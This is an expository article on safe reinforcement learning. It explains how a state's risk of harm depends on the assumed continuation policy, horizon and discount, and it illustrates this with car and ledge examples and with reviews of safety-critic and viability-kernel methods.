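# Which policy to assume when estimating a state's risk of leading to harm

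## What it means for a state to be risky, and why a policy must be named

In robotics, control engineering and machine learning, the risk of a state is the probability that an agent in that state will later reach a harmful outcome, such as a collision or an overflowing tank. Engineers use estimates of risk to decide when a machine should stop and which situations a learning system should avoid. Risk depends on what the agent does next as well as on the world, so estimating it requires an assumption about the agent's behaviour. Different assumptions can give very different estimates for the same state.

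A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 30 metres away. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after a distance of v²/2a. A driver who brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 25 metres, with 5 to spare. A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle at nearly 13 metres per second. The state, here the car's position and speed, is the same in both cases, but it is safe only for the first driver. Even that driver crashes if they hesitate for more than a quarter of a second before braking, because the car covers the spare 5 metres in that time.

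Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give a related example of two cars in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. One is too fast and too close to a pedestrian to stop in time, even if it brakes immediately; the other still has room to slow down. They call a state irrecoverable if every possible sequence of actions from it leads to a safety violation. If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², every point closer than 25 metres is irrecoverable at this speed. Beyond 50 metres, both drivers stop in time. Between those distances, including at 30 metres, whether the car stops in time depends on who is driving.

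### States, policies and harm

Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore contain everything that matters, which for the car means both speed and distance.

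Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, show what goes wrong when the state is incomplete. They control a tank whose liquid level must stay within limits. If the state records only the time, an agent that remembers keeping the outflow shut knows that an overflow has become more likely, but the state doesn't include that information. Once the state is complete, they write, "the risk does not depend on past actions, but on future actions only".

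The agent's future actions come from a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The harm set is the set of states that count as harm having occurred. State risk is the probability that an agent starting from a state and following a stated policy ever enters the harm set. Geibel and Wysotzki give this definition, and *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) adopts it, along with the remark that the risk of a non-terminal state depends on the actions the policy selects. The continuation policy is the policy assumed to act from the judged state onward.

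Action risk is the probability of harm if the agent takes a particular action and then follows the continuation policy. It is more useful than state risk for comparing an agent's options, but it still requires a continuation policy because most actions leave further decisions to make.

Risk here means the probability that a state leads to harm, not how widely returns vary. Geibel and Wysotzki found that in their test problem, a policy that ran into the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance in its returns than one that reached the goals as fast as possible. Attaching a large penalty to harm and letting the agent maximise its reward also helps little, because the agent will tend to avoid harm but nobody learns how probable harm is.

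The tools built for rewards can also compute this probability. If a run receives a penalty of 1 when it first enters the harm set and no other penalties, its total is either 1 or 0, so the expected total is exactly the probability of harm. Safety critics, which are learned functions that estimate state or action risk, use this method.

A state's risk is defined only relative to a policy. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives the formal reason: a Markov decision process on its own has no probability space over its runs. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities that the agent picks each action and that the world moves to each next state. Without a policy, the action probabilities are missing. A policy supplies them and turns the decision process into a Markov chain, in which states follow one another with fixed probabilities, so the probability of harm is a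 definite number. People often take the lowest or highest such number over all policies, but that is also a choice of policy.

### The ledge example

A small invented example gives these definitions something to work on. An agent stands on open ground, O, where it can stay or approach a ledge, L. On the ledge it has four actions:

| Action on L | Ends safe | Harm | Still on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
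| Freeze | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Proceed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lunge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

There is also a state D, which neither O nor L leads to. In D, every action brings harm with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent in D.

Suppose the agent follows policy A. On open ground, it approaches the ledge half the time and otherwise stays. On the ledge, it retreats with probability 0.1 and proceeds with probability 0.9. Let r be its risk on L. Retreating contributes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Proceeding contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in immediate harm, plus 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 times r, because the agent may end up on the ledge again, facing the same risk. So r = 0.092 + 0.18r, which gives r ≈ 0.112.

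The risk on O is also 0.112, because staying only postpones the approach, and an agent that approaches half the time will eventually reach the ledge. Action risk therefore differs from the everyday idea of a safe action. Staying on open ground hurts nobody, but its action risk is 0.112 with policy A as the continuation, because the agent follows A from the next step on.

On the ledge, three of the four actions settle the outcome immediately, so their action risks are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.9 under any policy. The action risk of proceeding depends on the policy, because the agent may end up on L again. It is 0.1 plus 0.2 times the risk of being on L, which gives 0.122 if the agent continues with policy A, 0.104 if it would retreat next time, and 0.28 if it would lunge.

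### How far ahead to look

The definition covers the probability of ever entering the harm set, but many working systems use finite-horizon risk, which is the probability of entering it within a set number of steps. Finite-horizon risk never decreases as the horizon lengthens, and it approaches the risk with no time limit. For policy A on the ledge, it is 0.092 over one step and 0.109 over two, compared with 0.112 with no limit. On open ground, it is zero over one step, because the agent cannot get past the ledge in a single step, and 0.103 over five.

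These gaps matter if a state is labelled dangerous when its risk exceeds a threshold, say 0.1. Under policy A, the ledge becomes dangerous when the horizon grows from one step to two. The label for open ground changes when the horizon grows from four steps to five. In the car example, a one-second horizon would make 30 metres safe for both drivers, and even for one who never brakes, because the car would still take a second and a half to reach the obstacle.

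Thomas and colleagues handle this by assuming that harm follows an irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps. For a car, they note, the time needed to stop completely bounds how far ahead the agent must plan. The assumption is reasonable for their setting, in which actions have predictable outcomes. It doesn't cover state D, where harm has probability 0.5 within one step and 0.999 within ten, but is never certain within a finite number of steps.

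Over an unlimited horizon, risk can fail to distinguish careful agents from careless ones. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm at every step has a risk of about 0.095 over a hundred steps and 0.63 over a thousand. Over an unlimited run its risk is 1, the same as for an agent with a one-in-ten chance at every step. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) states the general rule that the chance of staying safe forever is the chance of reaching, unharmed, a region of the safe set that the system never leaves. If there is no such region, the chance is zero. Gaussian noise added at every step makes it zero, because the noise will eventually be large enough to push the system out of any bounded region.

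*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) proves a sharper version for systems with bounded disturbances. A system has a positive chance of staying forever in a closed and bounded safe set, from at least one starting state, if and only if the set contains a robust invariant set, meaning a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. In the ledge example, open ground is such a region for an agent that always stays there, but not for an agent following policy A.

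Many learning methods use neither kind of horizon and instead discount the future, counting harm at step N as γ to the power N, where γ is a number below 1. The safety critic in *SEVI* (2026), a method for training real robots, estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after the robot takes an action and then follows its policy.

Discounted risk is exactly the probability of reaching harm before a random stopping time that is independent of the agent. With γ = 0.9, it is as if the world had a 0.1 probability of ending before each step. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) work this out in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* for the general problem of reaching one set of states before another. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also interprets γ as the probability that an episode continues.

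Discounting gives the equations behind the estimate a single solution, and Geibel and Wysotzki suggest it as a way to stop their learning algorithm from oscillating. But they also note that discounted risk never exceeds the true probability and can fall below it. With γ = 0.9, state D has a discounted risk of only 0.82, although harm there is certain. Policy A's risk on the ledge drops from 0.112 to 0.099, just under the limit of 0.1, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. With γ = 0.99, the figures rise to 0.98 and 0.111. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves that, for a fixed policy, the discounted quantity tends to the undiscounted probability as γ approaches 1.

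So a risk figure needs a stated horizon and discount as well as a policy. The ledge figures that follow are undiscounted and have no time limit, so only the policy varies.

### The range of possible answers

The minimum risk of a state is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, and the maximum risk is the highest. There are infinitely many policies, since an agent may randomise or let its choices depend on the past. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) restates a classical result that among the policies that optimise the probability of reaching a set, at least one picks a single fixed action in each state, so the search can be limited to a finite number of policies. Efficient algorithms find both extremes even in large models. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) also defines both extremes for a limited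 number of steps.

The ledge has two actions on O and four on L, so there are only eight such policies to check, and this can be done by hand. On L, the risk is 0.02 if the agent retreats, 0.05 if it freezes, and 0.9 if it lunges. If it proceeds every time, r = 0.1 + 0.2r, so the risk is 0.125. The minimum on L is therefore 0.02 and the maximum is 0.9. On O, the minimum is 0, for an agent that stays there, and the maximum is 0.9, for one that approaches and lunges. In D, r = 0.5 + 0.5r under every policy, so the minimum and maximum are both 1. This makes D a dead-end, a state from which harm is certain whatever the agent does.

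Every other policy's risk lies between the lowest and the highest by definition, and the ledge illustrates this. If an agent on L always uses the same mixture of actions, its risk is a weighted average of the four figures 0.02, 0.05, 0.125 and 0.9, so it must lie between 0.02 and 0.9. For policy A, the weights are 0.12 on retreating and 0.88 on proceeding, which again gives 0.112. An agent that mixes retreating and lunging can have any risk from 0.02 to 0.9, and its risk is exactly at the limit of 0.1 if it lunges one time in eleven.

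The same limit therefore gives the ledge different labels:

| Continuation policy | Risk on O | Risk on L | Risk in D | Label of L at a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on O; retreat on L (minimum) | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | Not dangerous |
| Approach, then freeze | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | Not dangerous |
| Policy A | 0.112 | 0.112 | 1 | Dangerous |
| Approach, then always proceed | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | Dangerous |
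| Approach, then lunge (maximum) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | Dangerous |

The ledge is the same in every row, and its transition probabilities are known exactly, so better data would not settle its label. State D can be labelled without naming a policy. A state is dangerous under every policy if its minimum risk over all policies exceeds the limit, and under no policy if its maximum risk is within the limit. The label depends on the policy only for states in between, such as the ledge and the car at 30 metres.

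A state's risk depended on the policy in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid of 36 squares. Eleven squares along two edges are error states, two others are goals, and a move goes in an unintended direction with probability 0.21. They set the limit on risk at 0.13. Under the policy that minimises risk, only the eleven error squares exceed it. Under the policy that collects the most reward, two more squares do, each next to an error square. This is a small difference, two of the 25 non-error squares in a toy grid, but it is due entirely to the policy, because the layout and the chance of slipping were the same in both cases.

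The research literature has no agreed convention, and "safe" has several meanings. *On reachability of Markov decision processes* (2023) computes the lowest probability of ever reaching a set of failure states. By that measure the ledge passes, because its lowest probability is 0.1. *PrIC3* (2020), a verification algorithm, defines a model as safe only if the maximum probability of reaching a bad state is within the threshold. A model that starts on the ledge fails, and so does one that starts on open ground. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a method for robots that handle objects, an action counts as risky when its risk of a violation over a fixed number of steps, under the robot's own task policy, exceeds a threshold. By that definition, the ledge would pass or fail for an agent that follows policy A depending on the number of steps.

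Some papers give these quantities different names. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) uses "long-term safety" for the chance of remaining safe under the current controller, and "long-term avoidance" for the possibility of avoiding unsafe events independently of the current policy. In other papers the difference is easy to miss. *RECREG* (2026) describes a safety filter, which replaces actions it judges too risky, and defines safe states by what would happen under a separate backup policy. Recovery RL, a similar method with its own backup policy, judges states by what would happen under the task policy and backup combined. An agent and its filter together form one policy, so their combined risk lies between the minimum and maximum over all policies, which are 0.02 and 0.9 in the ledge example.

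## Risk under the agent's current policy

The most direct choice of continuation policy is the one the agent already follows. Current-policy risk is the state risk if the agent keeps following that policy. It is a forecast about one particular agent, and anyone who can run that agent can check it by starting the agent in the state many times and counting how often harm follows.

The current policy includes any randomness in the agent's behaviour, such as the random actions learning agents often take to explore. If an agent on the ledge follows policy A nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the four actions at random, its risk rises from 0.112 to 0.132, mostly because it now lunges one time in forty. If an engineer measures risk with exploration switched on and then deploys the agent with it switched off, the measured risk is for a different policy from the one deployed.

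### Counting runs

An engineer can estimate policy A's risk on L by starting the agent there, letting it act until the run ends, and recording 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The average over n runs has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the true risk. With r = 0.112 and 100 runs, the standard error is about 0.03, more than twice the gap between the risk and the limit of 0.1. The engineer would see ten or fewer harms about four times in ten, and would then label the ledge not dangerous.

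Reducing the standard error to 0.006, half the gap, takes about 2,800 runs. The label is then wrong only about 2% of the time. But those runs would include about 310 harms, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real ledge. Rarer harms need even more runs. Estimating a risk of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 runs. A hundred runs without harm show only that the risk is probably below 0.03.

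Many real systems can't return to exactly the same state, so the data may contain only one run per state. Each visit to the ledge then gets a risk label of 1 or 0, depending on whether that run ended in harm, and neither is close to 0.112. A learner can still recover the risk by averaging over visits to similar states from many separate runs. The runs must be separate because a single run that passes through 500 states on its way to harm produces 500 labels of 1 from one outcome.

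### The safety-critic equation

A safety critic can learn from single steps instead of complete runs. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs on an equation that relates the risk at one step to the risk at the next:

Q(s,a) = C(s) + (1 − C(s)) γ E[Q(s′,a′)]

Q(s,a) is the action risk of taking action a in state s. C(s) is 1 if s is in the harm set and 0 otherwise, so a state in the harm set has a risk of 1. The factor 1 − C(s) then removes any later risk, so that harm counts only once. Outside the harm set, C(s) is 0, so the risk is the average risk at the next step multiplied by the discount γ. The average is over the next state s′, which depends on the world, and the next action a′, which the policy picks.

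For proceeding on the ledge under policy A, without a discount, this is the familiar sum 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.112, or 0.122.

The critic can arrive at the 0.112 by starting with zero risk outside the harm set and applying the equation repeatedly. Each round extends the horizon by one step, so for policy A on L the estimates are the finite-horizon risks, which rise from 0.092 to 0.112. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table of values, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the equation over recorded steps.

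The continuation policy enters the equation only through a′. If a′ came from an agent that lunges, the same equation would give proceeding a risk of 0.28. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that training on everything the agent has ever done can cause this problem. If the records include a random early policy, even a cautious action can look unsafe because risky actions followed it. They instead use runs in which the critic has already blocked the riskiest actions. Another remedy is to keep the recorded next state, which depends only on the world, and draw a new a′ from the current policy.

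With γ below 1, the output is a discounted risk, not the plain probability of harm. Srinivasan and colleagues use γ to limit how far back from a failure the signal spreads. With γ = 0.99, harm that is certain to happen in 230 steps has a score of about 0.099, the same as a one-in-ten chance of harm at the next step. A limit on the critic's output therefore allows much more risk in the distant future than in the near future.

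### Checking a forecast while the agent acts

If an agent follows the assumed policy and the risk estimates are correct and undiscounted, the expected risk at the next step equals the current risk in any state outside the harm set. This is because the current estimate already averages over everything that could happen next. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The property follows from a recursive formula for the probability of a violation, which Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

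From the ledge, policy A leads to harm with probability 0.092, back to the ledge with probability 0.18, and to safety with probability 0.728. The risks in those outcomes are 1, 0.112 and 0. Their average, weighted by probability, is 0.092 + 0.18 × 0.112 ≈ 0.112, which equals the ledge's current risk. Any single step changes the risk a lot or not at all, but over many steps the rises and falls should cancel out.

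If the average next risk doesn't match its expected value, the agent isn't following the assumed policy or the estimates are wrong. An agent that always retreats from the ledge will have an average next risk of 0.02, which after a hundred visits is about three standard errors below the expected 0.112. An agent that always proceeds is much harder to detect. Its average next risk is 0.122, and that difference takes about 3,000 visits to reach two standard errors.

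Discounted estimates drift upward even when they are correct, because the equation multiplies the next risk by γ. With γ = 0.99, the expected next estimate is about 1% higher than the present one, so an engineer running the check has to multiply the next estimate by γ before comparing the two. The check also can't detect a wrong constant in a region that the agent never leaves. If an agent always stays on open ground and its critic gives O a risk of 0.4, the next estimate is always 0.4, although the true risk is 0. The estimates therefore need to be tied to runs that end in harm or in known safety.

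### Biasing the estimate upward

Errors in a critic can do more damage than their average size suggests, because an agent that seeks high reward and low estimated risk will tend to choose actions whose risk the critic underestimates. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) therefore train the critic to overestimate risk. They add two terms to the usual squared error, one that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and one that lowers the estimates for actions in the recorded data. A weight α sets the strength of both terms.

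In a problem small enough for a table of values, one update with these terms adds α(π/β − 1) to each action's estimate, where π is the probability that the current policy picks the action in a given state and β is the action's share of the data for that state. The bias is largest for actions that the policy favours but the data rarely contain.

Suppose the records on the ledge come from an agent that retreated half the time and proceeded the other half, and α is 0.02. Policy A proceeds with probability 0.9, so the estimate for proceeding rises from 0.122 to 0.138, and the estimate for retreating falls from 0.02 to 0.004. Averaged over policy A's actions, the estimated risk rises from 0.112 to 0.125. The critic overestimates the policy's overall risk, but not the risk of every action. If all the records come from policy A, π equals β and the bias disappears.

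Before each move, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy. If none has an estimated risk below a threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is lower when the agent failed more often in the previous round of training, and it never exceeds 0.0003 with the settings in the experiments.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each updated policy fails with a probability of at most

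χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

In this bound, χ is the chosen limit on failures, ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and Δ is the average overestimate. The agent's policy may change by at most δ in one update, and ε is the largest difference in any state's risk from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one.

The bound can be very loose. The experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which makes the last term 1,400 times ε. The proof allows ε to be as large as 2, in which case cancelling the last term would take an overestimate of about 28, but the critic's output cannot exceed 1. The guarantee is informative only if ε is small, meaning that no update changes any state's risk by much.

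The experiments are better evidence for the method. They covered five simulated tasks, including a car avoiding traps, a robot arm pushing a block without toppling it, and a four-legged robot learning to walk. The agent received only a signal of whether it had failed. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. The plotted results come from only four random seeds.

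Failures continued even with the limit set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing the action with the lowest estimate when none passes breaks the guarantee during that period. Without this exception, a critic with too much bias would reject every action and the agent would stop.

### Adding caution only where the critic is uncertain

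A conservative critic may also guide the agent poorly. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that a general upward bias can shrink the differences between the critic's estimates for safe and unsafe actions. Policies learn from those differences, so learning stalls.

The uncertain safety critic varies the weight of the conservative term across recorded steps. For each step, it calculates how much a small change to that record would alter its parameters. A large effect indicates that the critic has little other evidence to rely on. The weight grows with the logarithm of this effect, and doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

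After each update, the method also picks the most uncertain steps and interpolates artificial cost targets for them from nearby states and actions where the critic's estimates are less uncertain. This works best if risk changes gradually. Where risk changes abruptly, the nearest examples with low uncertainty may all be on the safe side.

Bethell and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. In two of them, a simulated car drives to a goal (CarGoal2) or presses buttons (CarButton1) while avoiding hazards. The cost limit in both is 5.0 per episode:

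| Critic | CarGoal2 reward | CarGoal2 cost | CarButton1 reward | CarButton1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.74 | 5.36 | 6.20 | 9.50 |
| Ordinary | 7.54 | 5.65 | 5.12 | 5.96 |
| Conservative | 8.65 | 5.28 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Uncertain | 8.84 | 5.05 | 6.38 | 6.01 |

The uncertain critic earned the highest reward in both tasks. It also had the lowest cost in CarGoal2, but in CarButton1 the conservative critic's cost was lower. The reduction of about 40% in violations claimed in the paper's summary matches the CarButton1 comparison with an agent that has no critic. Every average cost in the table is above the limit, and the reported spreads, from 1.3 to 3.0, are larger than most of the differences between the critics.

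Bethell and colleagues also compared the critics' maps of predicted cost in CarGoal2 with the true hazards. The error in the maps' gradients, which guide the policy, was 0.10 for the uncertain critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 1.95 for the conservative one. This supports their complaint about flattened estimates. But the conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, 0.04, compared with 0.08 for the uncertain critic.

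### Probability of harm for a given policy and for the safest one

The costs in these tests are totals, so each hazard an agent enters during an episode adds to its cost. An average cost of 5 could mean five violations in every episode or fifty in one episode out of ten. The probability of harm is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

Ganai and colleagues separate the two with a reachability estimation function, which counts harm once per run, however long the agent stays in the harm set. Its expected value is the state risk. They define it both for a given policy and for the safest policy. On the ledge, the state risk is 0.112 under policy A and 0.02 for an agent that retreats.

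"Safest" here means having the lowest expected discounted cost, which isn't always the lowest probability of harm. Suppose one policy has a 0.1 chance of harm with cost 10, and another has a 0.5 chance of harm with cost 1. The second counts as the safest because its expected cost is lower, even though its risk is 0.5 and the first policy's is only 0.1.

The learning rule is close to the safety-critic equation. The estimate for a state moves towards 1 if the state is in the harm set, and otherwise towards γ times the estimate for the next state. The policy changes during training, so the result depends on how fast the estimate is updated. Ganai and colleagues update it more slowly than the policy, aiming for it to reach the safest policy's risk as the policy improves.

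With the same equation and network, a faster learning rate made the estimate converge to the current policy's risk instead. The agent became too cautious and earned less reward. A much slower learning rate also hurt performance, because the penalty on violations could grow very large before the estimate caught up.

With the intended learning rate, their method generally earned the highest reward of the safety-constrained methods they tested, with few or no violations. On one button-pressing task, another method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations.

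### Cautious agents and rare behaviour

An agent that always retreats from the ledge has a current-policy risk of 0.02 there. The forecast is correct, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the drop is, since flat ground with a 2% chance of a harmful stumble would get the same score. The 0.02 depends on the agent's caution as well as the place, so it may not hold for a clumsier robot sent there.

Action risk provides some of the missing information. Lunging on the ledge has an action risk of 0.9 even if the continuation policy is cautious, because the definition allows any first action. But action risk covers only one departure from the agent's usual behaviour. Approaching the ledge from open ground has an action risk of just 0.02, because under the cautious policy the agent then retreats. None of the scores on O show that approaching and then lunging would be disastrous.

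The critic also has to learn the 0.9 from data, and an agent that never lunges produces no data about lunging. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' upward bias doesn't solve this, because its two terms act only on actions that the policy chooses or the records contain. The estimate for lunging is then whatever the network happens to extrapolate. Srinivasan and colleagues accept that an agent has to visit unsafe states to learn about them, so they first train it in a practice environment where failures are tolerable.

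Rare behaviour causes a similar problem even when the forecast concerns only the agent's own actions. Suppose an agent on the ledge lunges once in 1,000 visits and otherwise retreats. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded visits contain no lunge. Missing the lunges barely changes the estimate here, which would be 0.02 when the true risk is 0.021. But if retreating were perfectly safe, the total risk would be 0.0009, all of it from lunges. In that case, 1,000 runs would show no harm about 40% of the time, although the agent would cause about 900 harms over a million visits.

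More runs help if the rare behaviour happens by chance, but not if it has a trigger that never occurs in testing. In that case, the trigger is part of the state, and all the test runs started from states without it.

Several methods published in 2026 try to account for thin data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trains several critics to predict the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps. It combines their predictions into a deliberately cautious estimate because, according to the paper, a single critic can be overconfident about states that the data rarely cover. Training also gives more weight to imminent violations than to distant ones. This may produce a useful warning, but a critic trained this way no longer estimates how often harm actually occurs.

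*SHAPO* (2026) applies caution to the policy's updates instead, on the grounds that uncertainty is greatest where the agent's own runs provide little data. In simulated tests, this reduced total failures during training, and applying the technique to the policy mattered more than applying it to the critic.

Disagreement between critics is a useful sign of missing data, but it doesn't measure danger. *BCPPO* (2026), which also trains several critics on different selections of the data, cautions that disagreement can come from limited coverage or unstable training and doesn't prove an action unsafe. Disagreement also doesn't capture the randomness of the outcome. Critics with plenty of data could all estimate policy A's risk on the ledge at 0.112, and about one run in nine would still end in harm. Critics whose training data contains no lunges could also give similar but wrong estimates of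 the risk from one.

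## Risk under the best possible recovery

A state's risk under the agent's current policy can be low because the state is safe or because the agent is careful. Minimum risk removes the effect of the agent's habits by assuming that, from that state onward, whoever is in control acts in the way most likely to avoid harm. If minimum risk is high, harm is likely under every policy, whereas if it is low, harm can probably be avoided, although the agent may not avoid it.

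### The minimum-risk equation

A small change turns the safety-critic equation into one for minimum risk. Instead of averaging over the actions the policy might pick next, it uses the next action with the lowest risk:

Q_min(s,a) = C(s) + (1 − C(s)) E[min over a′ of Q_min(s′,a′)]

As before, C(s) is 1 in the harm set and 0 elsewhere. The average now covers only the next state s′, which depends on the world. A state's minimum risk is the lowest Q_min among its actions. On the ledge, retreating has the lowest, 0.02.

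This equation doesn't use the action that the agent took next in the records, so a careless policy's later actions can't make a cautious action look unsafe. But the records still have to include cautious actions and the states they lead to.

Without a discount, the equation can have several solutions. An agent on open ground (O) can stay there, so the equation requires only that O's risk equal the smaller of itself and the ledge's risk, which is true of any number from 0 to 0.02. A learner that starts with every estimate at 0 correctly ends at 0, but one that starts at 1, with only the safe endings fixed at 0, stops at 0.02 because it never learns that staying put forever is harmless. With a discount below 1, the equation has only one solution.

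### Computing the viability kernel

If every action has only one possible outcome, a state's minimum risk is either 0 or 1. The states with a minimum risk of 0 make up the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy avoids harm forever.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) builds on the classical procedure for computing the kernel. The procedure starts with the safe set, which contains every state outside the harm set. Each round deletes the states that have no action certain to lead to a remaining state. If K(k) is the set that remains after k rounds, then K(k+1) = K(k) ∩ Pre(K(k)), where Pre(K) is the set of states with at least one action that leads into K with probability 1. From any state in K(k), the agent can be sure of avoiding harm for k steps. Wang and Zhang prove that the sets shrink to the kernel if the safe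 set is closed, the available actions form a closed and bounded set, and the probabilities of the outcomes vary continuously with the state and action.

If each step lasts one second, the car travelling at 20 m/s and braking as hard as it can covers 16 metres in the first step and 24 in the first two, and it stops after 25 metres. At this speed, the first round therefore deletes distances up to 16 metres, the second up to 24 and the third up to 25, and later rounds delete nothing more.

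*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with five states. A spaceship hovers above the ground, and gravity gets stronger as it descends. It can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. State 5 is a crash. In state 4 the ship hasn't crashed yet, but neither thrust level can prevent it, so the first round deletes state 4. States 1, 2 and 3 each have an action that keeps the ship within these three states, so the second round deletes nothing and the three states are the kernel.

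### Allowing a small risk

The same procedure gives a less useful answer on the ledge. The first round removes state D because every action there has a 50% chance of harm. But it also removes L, because even retreating has a 2% chance of harm and Pre requires certainty. Only open ground and the safe endings remain.

A strict kernel thus puts a state with a 2% risk of harm in the same class as a state where harm is certain. The kernel can be empty in systems where every action carries some small risk.

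A threshold on minimum risk repairs this. A state is p-irrecoverable if its minimum risk is at least p:

| State | Minimum risk | In the strict kernel | 0.01-irrecoverable | 0.1-irrecoverable | Dead-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| L | 0.02 | No | Yes | No | No |
| D | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When p is 1, only the dead-ends meet the definition. As p approaches 0, the set of states that don't meet it shrinks towards the strict kernel.

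*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related definition. Its kernel contains the states from which some policy stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper limits the horizon because it allows unbounded noise, which rules out guarantees over unlimited time.

An agent that always moves from one state in the strict kernel to another stays safe forever. The probabilistic version does not guarantee this, even if the agent avoids every 0.1-irrecoverable state. Suppose retreating from the ledge led back to open ground instead of ending the run. The agent could then approach and retreat repeatedly without entering a 0.1-irrecoverable state, with a 2% chance of harm on each visit. After six visits, its total risk would be 0.11. The total can exceed 0.1 because the limit applies to the risk under the best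 policy from each state, and the agent repeatedly departs from that policy.

### Learning which states are recoverable

Wang and Zhang's method learns the kernel from recorded steps, without a model of the world. In each round, a neural network learns to classify states. A recorded step counts as a positive example if it caused no violation and ended in a state that the previous round kept.

Although a later round can still delete a state that the network wrongly kept, it can't restore one that was wrongly deleted, and that deletion may cause others. The method therefore gives more weight to positive examples and keeps a state if it estimates that at least 10% of the recorded behaviour there leads to a remaining state. It also protects any state that is followed in the records by a long enough run without harm.

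The first test was a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with a circular obstacle in its way. Wang and Zhang compared the learned sets with a reference that they computed on a fine grid. FISOR, an earlier method, learned from the same 200,000 recorded steps, while FVI, another earlier method, used the car's known equations of motion:

| Method | Overlap with reference | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Training time |
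|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

The new method has the best overlap, but it also calls the most unsafe states safe, which is the more dangerous error.

Wang and Zhang then used the estimates to check the actions of a policy that imitates good recorded runs. If an action fails the check, the agent picks from ten candidates the one with the lowest predicted cost. The agent stayed within the cost limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. Its average cost was 4% of the limit on the robot tasks and 3% on the driving tasks. On the driving tasks, another method, LSPC, earned more reward (0.71 compared with 0.58), but its average cost was 9% over the limit. All results are averages over three random seeds with 20 test runs each.

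Wang and Zhang's guarantee for the learned set assumes predictable outcomes, and the ledge example shows why. In state D, half of all steps cause no harm and end in D again. This is well above the 10% threshold, so every round would keep D, even though harm there is eventually certain. The separate check on actions requires a score of at least 0.99, so it would reject everything the agent could do in D, but only after the agent had entered the dead-end.

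Eisele and colleagues do allow for chance. They train a world model that estimates its own uncertainty, then use simulated runs to train a safety filter to avoid both failures and regions where the model is unreliable. The filter gets a reward of 1 for every step that avoids both, and −1/(1 − γ) when a run ends in either. If that happens after T steps, the discounted total is (1 − 2γ^T)/(1 − γ). Maximizing the expected total therefore minimizes the expected γ^T, which is the discounted risk with uncertain regions counted as harm. This reward pushes the filter towards minimum risk, although a second term discourages it from restricting the agent more than necessary.

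In tests on a cart balancing a pole and a simulated two-legged walker, with ten random seeds each, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three methods compared with it. On the cart, it had at most one failure per seed. One of the other methods, which has no safety mechanism, performed the tasks better. The low failure counts depend on data collected beforehand and on a model that is accurate wherever its estimated uncertainty is low.

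### How many safe actions remain

Two states with the same minimum risk can leave very different amounts of room for error. In state 3 of the spaceship example, only one of the three actions avoids a crash. The state is in the kernel and its minimum risk is 0, but a pilot who picks at random will probably crash.

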